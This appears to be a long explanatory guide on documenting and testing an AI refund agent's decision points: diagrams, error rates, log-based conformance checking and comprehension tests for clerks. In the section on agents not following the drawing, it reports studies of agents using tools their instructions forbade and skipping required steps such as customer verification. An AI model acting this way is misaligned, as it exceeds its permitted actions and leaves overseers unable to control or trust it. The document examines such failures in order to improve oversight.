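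For the refund agent, the audit would identify at least four judgements: whether the customer wants a person, whether the message concerns one of the sensitive subjects, whether the policy allows a refund, and how likely the agent is to be wrong. A team that followed the fourth step literally might miss some of these, because the model may guess "yes" or "no" about an injury without producing a confidence score.

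#### Impact and reversibility

To decide how much to show, Yocco sorts actions by their impact and by whether anyone can reverse them.

| | Reversible | Irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| Low impact | Act, and leave a brief notice or log entry (renaming a file) | Confirm, with a simple undo option (archiving an email) |
| High impact | Notify the user and keep a trail for review (sending a draft to a client) | Explain the planned action and ask for permission (deleting a server) |

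The aim is to save interruptions for the actions that most need them. For the refund agent, a $400 payment has a high impact and is hard to recover, so both the matrix and rule 4 require permission first.

Some of the examples don't fit their cells. An action with a working undo button is reversible, and a company can't take back a draft that a client has read. The retailer should therefore ask what undoing each action would involve. It can't undo a $30 refund once the money has left, but the software could hold small payments for an hour so that staff could cancel them. The matrix also leaves out how likely the agent is to be wrong, which is the basis of rule 5.

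#### A record that lasts

Live messages help only people who watch them. In a follow-up, *Practical Interface Patterns For AI Transparency (Part 2)* (2026), Yocco describes insurance underwriters who prepare fifty quotes a day. They start the agent, switch to their email and come back for the result. If they expect $500 to $600 and see $550, they accept it. If they see $900, they need to know why, but the message about a high-risk surcharge has disappeared, so they work out the quote by hand. Yocco recommends keeping a permanent record of how the agent reached its result.

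The refund agent could record which row of the decision table it applied. A clerk who opens a $70 claim and sees "Row 6: estimated chance of error 20%" would know why the claim had come to them and where to find the rule.

### When the agent doesn't follow the drawing

The main objection to all these diagrams is that they show what the designers intended, while the model may do something else. Recent experiments by Fournier, Limonad and David (2025), in *Agentic AI Process Observability*, support this objection. They gave three cooperating agents the same sum, 1 + 2 − 3 × 4 / 5, in 290 separate runs. A manager agent was meant to delegate the work to a calculator agent, which would do the arithmetic with a set of tools. In most runs, the manager used the tools directly, although its instructions prohibited this. The researchers then gave the manager an empty list of tools, which looked like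 an enforced limit, but the manager still used some tools until they also made its instructions stricter.

*Agent Behavior Mining* (Vu, Körner and colleagues, 2026), a study from the software company SAP, compared 371 logged cases from a simulated coffee shop with the process its four agents should have followed. In some cases, the agent that took orders did not calculate the total. For one group of similar orders, the barista agent estimated the preparation time in 13 cases and skipped that step in four. The researchers provoked some failures on purpose, so these numbers don't indicate how often agents skip steps in a real business.

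An agent can reach the correct result by taking the wrong steps. *AgentLTL* (2026) shows two runs of an agent that received identical prompts and gave identical answers but took different steps. In *trajectory-judge* (2026), a retail refund agent must verify the customer before acting on an order. An agent could skip that check and still pay the right amount to the right person, and someone who looked only at the payments would not notice.

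How closely an agent follows a procedure depends partly on where the procedure is kept. In *Beyond IVR*, Balaji, Mishra and colleagues (2026) tested two designs in 703 simulated customer support conversations. In one, a single prompt contained the whole procedure. In the other, an ordinary program kept track of the current step, gave the model only the instructions and tools for that step, and chose the next step based on the result. A conversation scored zero if the agent missed, added or reordered a tool call. Otherwise, its score was the share of details that the agent entered correctly.

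| GPT-4o's average score | Whole procedure in the prompt | Program controls the steps |
|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 0.564 | 0.717 |
| Information complete and tools working | 0.871 | 0.873 |
| A tool fails | 0.511 | 0.857 |
| The customer leaves out information | 0.309 | 0.530 |

When everything went smoothly, the two designs did equally well. A manager who watches a successful demonstration could therefore miss that the agent stops following the diagram when something goes wrong. The models in this test date from 2024, and newer ones may follow long prompts better. The researchers' employer, Observe.AI, uses the program-controlled design in its clients' contact centres, so it has an interest in the result.

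Changes that never appear in a diagram can also alter the agent's path. *DRIP-R* (2026) tested four models on retail requests where the returns policy was ambiguous. Agents with a "very helpful" persona refused significantly fewer requests than those with a "direct" one. Whether customers got a refund or an escalation instead of a refusal depended on the model. If a retailer made its agent's tone friendlier, the flowchart would stay the same, but more claims might take the "yes" branch at "Does the policy allow a refund?"

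### Enforced routes, observed routes and fitted rules

Diagrams of an agent can look alike even though they come from different evidence. Readers need to know which evidence they are looking at.

| What the diagram contains | Where it comes from | What a reader can rely on | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforced routing | The program that moves a case between steps | The case can take only these routes | Whether the model chooses the right route |
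| Observed behaviour | Logs of past cases | These routes occurred, in these numbers | Rare routes, and any change since then |
| A simplified model | Rules that someone has fitted to the AI's decisions | The rules match most of those decisions | The AI's real reasons, and the cases that don't match |

A diagram from a design meeting doesn't belong in any of these rows until someone has checked it against the program or the logs.

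Developers can generate a drawing of enforced routing automatically. *Automated Safety Analysis for Agentic Workflows* (2026) describes workflows in which a fixed graph connects unpredictable agents, and the process pauses at certain points for a person's approval. Because developers fix the graph when they write the program, software can extract it from the code. In *GraphFlow* (2026), the diagram itself controls the process. It shows AI and human decisions as separate steps, and the system records their outcomes.

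Other tools draw what an agent did. *Graph of Trace* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes one that turns a scientific agent's steps into a graph while it works. Experts in AI, neuroscience and biology reported that the graph helped them understand the agent, but their reports don't prove that it did. Some products also show the agent's reasoning beside each step. In their study of agent interfaces, Feng and colleagues point out that this helps people supervise the agent only if the reasoning shown matches the process that produced the action, and that too much detail overwhelms people.

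A drawing of past behaviour also needs to be based on enough cases. Fournier and colleagues calculate that if an agent takes a certain route once in 100 runs, a tester needs more than 298 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it. A diagram the retailer made from a week of testing with 50 claims would probably omit that route.

The refund agent's flowchart mixes enforced rules with the model's judgements. "Is the refund over $500?" checks an enforced limit, while the model judges the answer to "Does the message mention an injury?" Both questions would normally be drawn as the same diamond with two arrows.

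If 40 claims a day mention an injury and the model misses 5% of them, two claims a day take the wrong path, or about 730 a year. As with missed legal threats, staff are least likely to notice the mistake when the claim is small.

### Simplified models of a black box

A clerk may want to know why the model recognises an injury in one message and misses it in another. A drawing of the routing can't explain this, and the calculations inside a language model are too complex to draw. One option is to collect many of the model's decisions and fit a few simple rules that reproduce most of them. The rules could look like an ordinary decision tree, with questions such as "Does the message mention heat?" and "Does it mention a part of the body?"

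*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues against using simple rules to explain a black box model. If the rules matched the model perfectly, nobody would need the model, so the rules must be wrong in some cases. Rules that agree with the model 90% of the time are wrong about the other 10%, and a reader who can't tell which cases those are has no good reason to trust the explanation of any particular case.

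Simple rules can also match a model's decisions without matching its reasons. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. Age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so a rule that uses race could reproduce many predictions of a model that doesn't. It would then be false to tell a defendant that the model's prediction was due to race. Rudin would call such rules "summaries of predictions" and, for high-stakes decisions, would replace the black box with a model that people can read. Rudin reports that three rules about age and past crimes predicted arrests as accurately as COMPAS.

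Newer evidence supports part of this argument. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *J-Miner*, fitted rules to small language models that sort text, for example into toxic and harmless messages. Rules with 16 variables matched an average of 88.8% of the models' decisions on six yes-or-no tasks. On 281 examples that the models got wrong, the rules matched only 66.2%. Such rules would therefore be least dependable for the injuries that the injury check missed, which are the decisions people most want explained. The variables' names could also confuse a non-specialist. In one example, the variables "worse" and "amazing" were both active although neither word appeared in the text.

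Several philosophers think that Rudin's argument proves too much. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, points out that scientists learn from models they know to be false. The ideal gas law assumes that molecules never interact, but it helps people understand how pressure, volume and temperature are related, and scientists know roughly when it fails. A simplified model of an AI system can likewise show what mattered most. Fleisher sets a stricter standard for reasons given to someone affected by a decision. If a bank tells an applicant that it refused a loan because of low income, income must have driven the decision.

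Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, agrees that inaccuracy alone isn't the problem. The London Underground map distorts the layout of the tunnels but works well for passengers. Under the theory Sullivan applies, a distortion is acceptable if it changes only things that don't affect the result. A Dutch model of nitrogen pollution treated pollution from roads as spreading only 5 kilometres but pollution from farms as spreading much further, which put too much of the blame on farms. Sullivan finds that leading methods for explaining AI often fail this kind of test.

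Hatherley and colleagues defend simplified explanations because they can help people in practice. They cite a study in which radiologists' accuracy in finding lung lesions rose by 4.7 percentage points when the AI also highlighted the parts of the X-ray that had influenced it. In another study, explanations helped people predict how a model's output would change. But they also cite studies in which explanations increased automation bias or made people and AI perform worse together, so a retailer can't assume its own explanation will help.

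These replies show that a simplified model can be useful, but they don't justify using one to tell a customer why the agent refused a claim. A diagram labelled "matches about nine in ten of the AI's decisions" might help clerks in training. The customer needs the true reason, and if nobody knows it, a clerk should decide the claim again and explain that decision. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) argues that even knowing what a model relies on doesn't establish how the thing it predicts works. For example, the injury check might rely heavily on the word "burned", which would be a poor sign of injury in a shop that sells cake tins.

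### Keeping the drawing accurate

The retailer can start by marking every judgement node, meaning a point where the model interprets something. A different shape labelled "AI judgement" is better than a colour, which is lost in black-and-white printing. To decide what to leave out, the retailer can use Zhu and colleagues' test that a simplification has to preserve the relationships that matter for its intended use. A clerk's diagram can omit the server checks, but it has to show that a model decides whether a message mentions an injury.

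Each of these nodes also needs a measured error rate. To measure missed injuries, the retailer can write test messages from past injury claims, in varied wording, and count how many the model misses. Measuring a rate of about 5% to within two percentage points takes roughly 460 messages. Checking a random sample of claims would be slower. If the retailer gets 2,000 claims a day and the model misses two injuries, a sample of 100 of the claims it didn't flag has only about a 10% chance of including one.

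The labels on the diagram might then read as follows, with invented results.

| Point in the diagram | Label |
|---|---|
| Does the customer ask for a person in the chat? | AI judgement: missed 8 of 200 test requests |
| Does the message mention an injury? | AI judgement: missed 23 of 460 test messages |
| Is the refund over $500? | Software check: blocked a $501 test refund |
| Is the estimated chance of error at most 12%? | Software check of an AI estimate: 15 of 300 sampled payments were wrong |

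The drawing should also include a number for false alarms. *Helping Customers in Distress* (2026), which describes an agent that questions customers and routes urgent cases, reports precision and recall above 90% for its handoffs. Precision is the share of handoffs that needed a person, and recall is the share of cases needing a person that reached one. At exactly 90% recall, the retailer would miss four of its 40 daily injury claims. Low precision would fill the clerks' queue with cases that don't need a person, such as complaints about burned cakes.

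The next task is to compare the diagram with what actually happens. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey, uses the term "agent log mining" for analysing agents' records to find abnormal behaviour and diagnose failures. One technique, conformance checking, comes from the study of ordinary business processes. The software records each step with a case number, a time and the name of whoever took it. A program then sorts each case's steps by time, compares them with the paths the diagram permits and lists any that are missing, extra or out of order. If a $240 refund goes from "amount checked" to "paid" without approval, the program flags it. Someone then has to find out whether the system or the diagram is wrong.

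This works only if the system records which branch it took. Yocco often finds that a system reports only that it is "working", so engineers have to add a separate signal for each step. The retailer should ask its supplier about this before buying the agent.

Conformance checking can't find a wrong judgement that leads down a permitted path. If the model misses a burn on a $60 claim, the log records that the model answered "no injury", that the amount was under $100 and that the software paid. Every step matches the diagram. Only the test messages, or a person who reads the original claim, can reveal the mistake, so the retailer needs both the log check and the error rates.

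People who manage business processes seem to want this kind of information. Vu and colleagues showed their coffee shop charts to 18 practitioners, and 78% chose variations in the agents' paths as the most valuable insight, ahead of performance (50%) and compliance (44%). One asked for a written paragraph explaining why the final result appeared, which suggests that charts alone may not be enough. The participants rated the charts' usefulness in a workshop, but the researchers didn't test whether the charts led to better decisions. SAP also sells software for this kind of analysis.

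Like the scope statement, each version of the diagram needs a date. It should also list the versions of the model and prompt that the retailer tested. Vu and colleagues note that an agent's behaviour can change after an update to either one, even if the official process stays the same. If the supplier replaces the model in January, every arrow on the refund diagram may still be correct, but "missed 23 of 460" will describe a model that the retailer no longer uses. The retailer should remove that figure until it has repeated the test.

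## Testing whether people understand the boundary

An accurate diagram doesn't help a clerk who misreads it. The retailer can find out whether readers understand the diagram only by asking them questions. Those questions have to test understanding, because people can like an explanation, or feel reassured by it, and still be wrong about what the agent will do.

### Liking, trust, recall and prediction

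| Outcome | Typical question | What a good score can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Liking | "How clear was the diagram?" | The reader found it clear and misunderstood it |
| Trust | "Would you rely on the agent?" | The agent doesn't deserve that much trust |
| Recall | "What is the most the agent can pay alone?" | The reader knows the figure but not which rules override it |
| Prediction | "What happens to this claim?" | The reader can predict what the agent usually does but not where it goes wrong |

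Satisfaction is easy to measure, but ratings reflect the whole product, not just the explanation. *How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (2025) compared versions of a coding agent by user satisfaction. Changing the underlying model shifted satisfaction by about 6% in one test and 8% in another, while adding or removing a planning step shifted it by only 3%. Users seemed to care more about the finished work than about how the agent produced it. Similarly, a customer who has just received $60 will probably rate the retailer's notice highly, whether or not they read it.

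High trust is good only if the agent deserves it. The user study in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) measures trust and judgement separately. Each participant sees eight answers from an AI system, four right and four wrong. Depending on their group, they might see each answer alone or with the model's reasoning, a summary of that reasoning, or an argument that the answer is correct. Participants rate their trust on a seven-point scale and earn 25 cents for each answer they judge correctly. Someone who believes all the answers, or none of them, earns $1 of the possible $2.

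Testing recall is closer to what the retailer needs, but a clerk can recite "the agent pays refunds up to $100" and still be wrong about an $80 claim that mentions a rash, which goes to a person under rule 2. Zhu and colleagues, who proposed the tested handover, warn that rehearsed responses can look like understanding in a test.

Prediction matters most for safe use, because people act on what they expect the agent to do with each case. If the model misses the rash and pays the $80, a clerk who thinks that only the amount matters will see nothing odd in the record. The clerk's wrong prediction doesn't affect where the claim goes, since the agent and its software do the routing.

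### Explanations that contain no information

In the 1970s, Ellen Langer and colleagues had a researcher ask people at a library photocopier to let them go first. When the researcher had a few pages to copy, 60% of people agreed to a request with no reason, and 94% agreed when the researcher claimed to be in a rush. But 93% also agreed when the researcher gave a reason that added no information, "because I have to make copies".

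In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) tried the same idea on software. Thirty people used a mock-up of a diet app to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. The app recommended salad for lunch. Ten participants saw no explanations, ten saw real ones describing the calculation and how certain the system was, and ten saw empty ones, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm."

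| Participants out of 10 who... | No explanation | Empty explanation | Real explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 | 9 | 10 |
| agreed that they felt they had understood how it worked | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| chose the salad | 0 | 4 | 4 |

The second row shows no sign that real information made people feel better informed than empty phrases did, which makes it the most awkward row for anyone who tests explanations by asking "Do you understand?" The groups were too small for the difference between eight and six to mean much.

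The real explanations did affect how people reasoned. Five participants in that group rejected the salad because, even with the system's high certainty, it didn't seem much better than the alternatives. A trust score would not have shown this reasoning. The study is preliminary because all 30 participants had a background in IT and nothing was at stake for them.

Poor explanations don't always raise trust. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) tested a system that classified images and explained each result. Participants significantly underestimated the system's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them. That result differs from Eiband's, perhaps because an explanation that looks wrong puts people off, while an empty one gives them nothing to object to. In both studies, though, explanations affected people's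 opinion of the system more than they should have.

Eiband and colleagues recommend comparing a real explanation with both an empty one and no explanation. Ooge, Kato and Verbert give the same advice after a study of 37 adolescents who used an e-learning system. The retailer could easily do this by giving half the readers its customer notice and the other half something like "Our AI agent carefully checks your request so that you get the right result." If both groups predict equally well what will happen to a claim, people aren't learning anything they can use from the real notice.

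### Tables, trees and text

Huysmans and colleagues (2011), in *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule based predictive models*, asked people to solve problems using decision tables, decision trees and two kinds of written rules. People were significantly more accurate, faster and more confident in their answers with the tables. They also voted the tables easiest to use, so their preference matched their performance in this case.

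Other formats worked better in other experiments. *Visualizing Rule Sets* (2021) describes one experiment in which people followed investment strategies better with trees than with tables, and another in which structured text worked better than both for finding particular conditions. In *Natural Language Specification of Reinforcement Learning Policies through Differentiable Decision Trees* (2021), 231 online participants predicted an agent's decisions from a tree, a short program or text. Scores were about 2.5 points higher with the tree than with text, and 1.4 points higher with the program. However, participants with more computing experience favoured trees and programs more, so a tree may help a retail clerk less.

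The results probably differ because the tasks were different. A table suits someone who has all the facts of a case and needs the matching row, while a tree suits someone who is collecting those facts one at a time. The retailer can find out which works better for its own staff by giving half of the new clerks the table and half the tree, then asking both groups the same questions.

The test should include some questions that take several steps to answer. *What makes classification trees comprehensible* reports on 69 people who answered 98 questions about decision trees, and the factor that mattered most was how far down the tree they had to go. On the refund tree, a claim from a customer who asks for a person ends at the first question, while a small refund takes four questions. Readers who do well on the first kind of claim may still make mistakes on the second.

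People don't always prefer shorter material. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018) describes an experiment by Huysmans and colleagues in which larger tables, trees and rule sets generally led to slower, less accurate and less confident answers. It also describes an older study in which medical experts rejected a set of rules as too short, and another in which 100 students rated some larger models as easier to understand. The experiment is the better guide for the retailer because it tested what people could do with the material, while the other two studies collected opinions.

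All of these experiments used rules, tables or trees. A swimlane diagram also requires readers to know what its symbols mean and to follow a case from one lane to another, so novices may well find it harder than a plain tree. The results about trees may therefore not apply to the retailer's swimlane.

### Learning where an AI goes wrong

People who work with an AI system for long enough build a mental model of it, a working idea of what it does. *From Use to Oversight* (2026) distinguishes functional models, which cover how to use a system, from structural models, which cover how it works. Someone who checks an AI's decisions most needs to know when the AI is likely to be wrong.

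*Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) tested how well people learn which cases an AI gets wrong. Online workers watched objects pass along an imaginary assembly line while an AI called Marvin advised them on which were defective. For each object, they could accept Marvin's advice or press a button that did the job correctly but earned nothing. Accepting good advice earned 4 cents and accepting bad advice cost 16, so accepting paid off only when Marvin was more than 80% likely to be right. The researchers had decided at random which objects counted as defective, so workers couldn't judge the objects themselves and could earn money only by learning when Marvin made mistakes.

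Each version of the game had 25 workers. In one version, Marvin was wrong about every small circle and right about everything else. One worker first concluded that Marvin was wrong about small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones, and took about 45 rounds to work out that colour was irrelevant. Workers scored lower when Marvin's errors followed two patterns, such as red squares and small circles, and generally scored lower when the objects had more features.

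Workers found Marvin's errors much harder to learn when they were partly random. When Marvin made mistakes on only one kind of object, the share of workers who made the better choice rose with practice and reached 100%. In another version, Marvin was wrong about 85% of the problem objects and 15% of the others, and the share making the better choice stayed close to 50%. The best strategy was the same in both versions, because accepting advice on an ordinary object still earned an average of 1 cent (0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16). But accepting it lost 16 cents about one time in seven, which made the right strategy look wrong.

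If anything, these results overstate how well refund clerks would do. The researchers discarded the lowest-scoring quarter of workers to remove people who weren't trying, but may also have removed some who were trying and couldn't learn the pattern. Workers also found out after every decision whether it was right, while a clerk who approves a bad refund may never hear about it.

In their design principles for agents, Zhu and colleagues rank consistent behaviour above accuracy. The retailer's figures show when that makes sense. Suppose one agent gets 20 claims in 100 wrong, all of a kind that staff can recognise in advance. Sending those 20 to a person costs $144, at $7.20 each including the cost of the reviewer's mistakes. A second agent makes only five errors in 100, but at random, and they cost $300 at $60 each. The less accurate agent is therefore the better choice. If the second agent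 made only two random errors, they would cost $120, and it would be the better choice.

There is little newer work on this question, and *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) reports that few earlier studies compared different patterns of AI error. Recent research suggests that people find current systems hard to predict. In *Neural Transparency* (2025), 80 people wrote instructions for a chatbot and predicted how strongly it would show traits such as empathy. They overestimated the desirable traits and underestimated the undesirable ones. The study compared their predictions with measurements inside the model, so it doesn't directly show how wrong they were about the chatbot's replies. Even so, a manager who writes "send all injuries to a person" in the agent's instructions may not be able to foresee how the agent will respond to them.

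The first-time users Shome and colleagues observed formed their ideas about the agents from results, because the products gave few clear cues beforehand. Some thought they had to give the agent one step at a time, but it treated the first step as the whole task. The workers in Bansal's study also learned from results, but they had many rounds of clear feedback. A retailer's customer who has had only two refunds, both paid within seconds, may expect the third to be instant too.

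The retailer can save people some of this trial and error by telling them where the agent goes wrong. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) uses the term "behavior descriptions" for details of how an AI performs on particular groups of cases. In experiments with 225 people on three tasks, including spotting fake reviews, these descriptions could improve decisions by helping people recognise the AI's failures. The retailer might tell its clerks, "The agent misses about one in 20 injury messages, most often when the customer describes a symptom without saying they are hurt." The detail about symptoms is invented, and the retailer would have to confirm it by checking which test messages the agent missed.

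### Clear models and missed mistakes

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) complicates the case for prediction. It reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with help from a model. In the first experiment, some of the 1,250 participants saw the model's formula, with either two or eight features of the apartment, others saw only its answers, and the rest had no model. Everyone with a model saw the same price predictions, so only the presentation differed.

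Before starting, participants had to say how many features the model used. All of them could recall the number, but some were better than others at predicting the model's prices. Those who saw the two-feature formula did best, as the researchers had expected.

Participants who saw the short formula predicted the model's prices better but didn't use the model better. On ordinary apartments, they followed its prices no more closely than participants who saw the eight-feature model as a black box, even though accepting those prices would have made participants more accurate. Those who saw the formula said they were slightly more confident in the model, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale.

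The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so its estimate was far too high. People who could see the formula, which showed the reason for the mistake, stayed closer to that estimate than people who couldn't. A repeat with 750 new participants and lower prices gave the same result.

The researchers suspected that the details of the formula distracted people from the unusual apartment, and the other two experiments support this. When participants estimated the prices before they saw the model, those shown the formula became better at correcting the model's mistakes. When a note pointed out that an apartment was unusual, the disadvantage of seeing the formula essentially disappeared.

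The experiments are good evidence that someone can predict what a system will normally do and still miss its mistakes, although the models were simple formulas and pricing an apartment is very different from supervising an agent. The retailer therefore needs to test both abilities. It can ask a clerk "What happens to an $80 claim that mentions a rash?" to check whether they know the rule. To find out whether they would notice that the agent had broken it, the retailer can show them such a claim and ask, "The agent paid this claim. Is anything wrong?" The clerk's screen could also highlight unusual claims, much as the note did for unusual apartments.

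### Progress messages and visible effort

Many agents show messages such as "Checking your order" while they work. Customers tend to like these messages, but that doesn't mean they have learned anything from them. In *The Labor Illusion*, Buell and Norton (2011) ran five experiments with simulated travel and dating websites. They found that people could prefer a site that made them wait but showed the work being done to one that gave identical results instantly.

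*Creating Reciprocal Value Through Operational Transparency* (Buell, Kim and Tsay, 2015) reports a similar finding with human staff. Customers who could watch the process thought the employees were working harder, and valued the service more. That may be fair to a cook, whose effort is real, but an agent's progress messages can create the same impression even if a timer produces them.

A customer can learn something from a progress message only if the message depends on what the agent did. If "Checking your photograph" appears three seconds into every chat, it will appear even when the photograph fails to upload. If the software instead shows the message only after opening the file, a customer who doesn't see it can tell that something went wrong.

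To see whether its messages inform people, the retailer could show three groups the same recorded refund request. One group would see no messages, another would see "Working hard on your request", and the third would see specific messages such as "Amount is over $100: waiting for staff to approve". Each participant would then rate the service and answer the question "Has the retailer decided to pay yet?" If both kinds of message raise the ratings but neither improves the answers, the messages reassure people without informing them.

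Reassurance has some value, since a customer who can see that the agent is still working is less likely to submit the claim twice. But it becomes a problem when it stops people from checking the agent's decisions. A customer who believes the agent has studied their photograph carefully may accept a wrong refusal they would otherwise have asked staff to review.

### The "Wait, Why?" test

Yocco, who uses a Decision Node Audit to look for the points where an agent makes a judgement, also proposes checking those points with users. In the "Wait, Why?" test, a user watches the agent complete a task and thinks aloud. The researcher notes the time whenever the user asks something like "Why did it do that?" or "Is it stuck?"

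In one study, people watched an assistant book a medical appointment. The screen didn't change for four seconds, and participants consistently asked whether the assistant was checking their calendar or the doctor's. Yocco split the wait into two messages, one for each calendar, and participants then expressed less anxiety. Yocco also recommends stating the purpose of each step, as in "Checking your calendar to find open times".

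The test is cheap and good at finding moments when people know they are confused. Suppose the retailer's customer mentions a rash and the chat replies, "A person will contact you by 15:00." If several testers ask, "Why can't it just pay me?", the message needs a reason, such as "because staff handle all claims that involve an injury".

Testers are much less likely to reveal a mistake they don't notice. A tester who sees "Reviewing your claim" and assumes a clerk is reading it has no reason to ask anything. Silence could mean the tester understands, has misunderstood or has stopped paying attention. The researcher should therefore stop the recording at a few points and ask what the tester thinks will happen next.

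Yocco also compares alternative messages by asking people which AI "feels safer", which measures trust. In one example, a user panics at the words "Executing trade", so the team changes the message to "Verifying sufficient funds". The new message may describe a real step, but if the agent is about to buy shares, the user was right to be alarmed and now has less chance to stop it. It would be better to ask the people shown each message what the agent is about to do.

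### A prediction test for the refund agent

The retailer's test could use the following eight claims, none of which appears in the training material. For each claim, readers choose one of four outcomes: the agent pays, the agent prepares a refund for staff to approve, a person handles the case, or the agent refuses the claim. The agent finds that a refund is due unless otherwise noted.

| Claim | Correct answer | What a wrong answer may reveal |
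|---|---|---|
| $80 for a sweater that "gave me a rash" | A person handles it | The reader looks only at the amount |
| $250 for a lamp that arrived broken | The agent prepares it and staff approve it | The reader confuses approving a refund with handling the whole case |
| $60 for a missing parcel, with a 5% estimated chance of error | The agent pays | The reader thinks that staff check every refund |
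| $60 for a missing parcel, with a 20% estimated chance of error | A person handles it | The reader thinks that the agent pays every small refund |
| $250 for a torn coat, and the customer writes "can I speak to someone?" | A person handles it | The reader doesn't know that rule 1 comes before rule 4 |
| $620 for an order that the warehouse confirms it never shipped | A person handles it | The reader thinks that the agent settles all clear cases |
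| Exactly $500 for a faulty camera | The agent prepares it and staff approve it | The reader is unsure which side of the limit $500 is on |
| $300 for a used item, and the agent finds that the policy doesn't cover it | The agent refuses it | The reader thinks that staff see every claim over $100 |

Someone who looks only at the amount will get four of the eight claims right. If the retailer had picked only ordinary claims, the same person could have got all eight right. The last claim tests the one-page scope statement as much as the reader, because the statement doesn't mention refusals. If nearly everyone gets a question wrong, the material is the first thing to check.

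Suppose 20 new clerks read the scope statement and take the test, and 17 of them (85%) correctly answer that a person handles the rash claim. Because the sample is small, the true figure for all such clerks could plausibly be anywhere from about 64% to 95% (the 95% confidence interval).

With 85 correct answers from 100 clerks, the interval narrows to about 77% to 91%. Asking 20 clerks all eight questions gives a less precise estimate than asking 160 clerks one question each, because a clerk who misunderstands the order of the rules will probably get several questions wrong.

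The retailer should decide what counts as a pass before it sees the results. If it wants to be reasonably sure that at least 80% of clerks understand the rule, the lower end of the confidence interval must be above 80%. That would take a perfect score with 20 clerks, or at least 88 correct answers with 100.

A small test is much better at finding problems than at measuring how common they are. If 15% of clerks share a misunderstanding, there is a 96% chance that at least one clerk in a group of 20 will have it, and a 56% chance in a group of five. The retailer can start with small groups, fix the problems it finds, and save the large test for the version it intends to keep.

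Customers need a different test. They can't see the estimated chance of error, and their notice doesn't mention injuries, so it would be unfair to ask them about the rash claim. Better questions would be "The agent has refused your $60 claim. Has a person looked at it?" and "What can you do next?" If customers need to know that staff handle injuries, the retailer has to add this to the notice before testing whether customers understand it.

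### Revising the material and retesting

The retailer should ask the three clerks who got the rash claim wrong to explain their answers, because the right correction depends on the reason. If two of them decided based on the $80 alone, the retailer could put "Check the subject before the amount" at the top of the page and add a worked example of a small claim that goes to a person.

The third clerk may have known the order of the rules but not thought of a rash as an injury. In that case the rule is unclear, and the retailer could change "injury" to "any injury or physical reaction, such as a burn, a rash or an illness". The agent's instructions probably use the same word. If a person can read "injury" too narrowly, the model might too, so the retailer should change the wording in both places and test the model with messages about rashes.

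The revised version should be tested on new readers, since the first 20 now know the answer. The test also needs some new claims. If the training page uses a rash as its example, the test should ask about something else, such as a candle whose smoke made someone cough. Otherwise it would only measure whether clerks remember the example.

A small improvement may also be luck. If 19 of the next 20 clerks answer correctly, the revision may have helped, but even if only 85% of clerks understood the material, at least 19 out of 20 would answer correctly about 18% of the time. To compare two versions properly, the retailer should test more clerks and randomly assign each one to a version.

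Clerks can do well on a test right after reading the material and forget the rules later, so the retailer should also retest some of them after a month. It should repeat the test whenever a limit changes, a new group starts using the material or a real case reveals a misunderstanding.

People should also be retested when the model changes, even if the new one makes fewer mistakes. Bansal and colleagues cite their earlier finding that a more accurate update can make people and AI perform worse together if it introduces errors where users had learned to trust the system. Suppose the old model was reliable on missing parcels and poor on electronics, and the new one is the reverse. Experienced clerks will keep checking the electronics cases closely and let the missing-parcel cases through, so the retailer should test them as well as the new staff.
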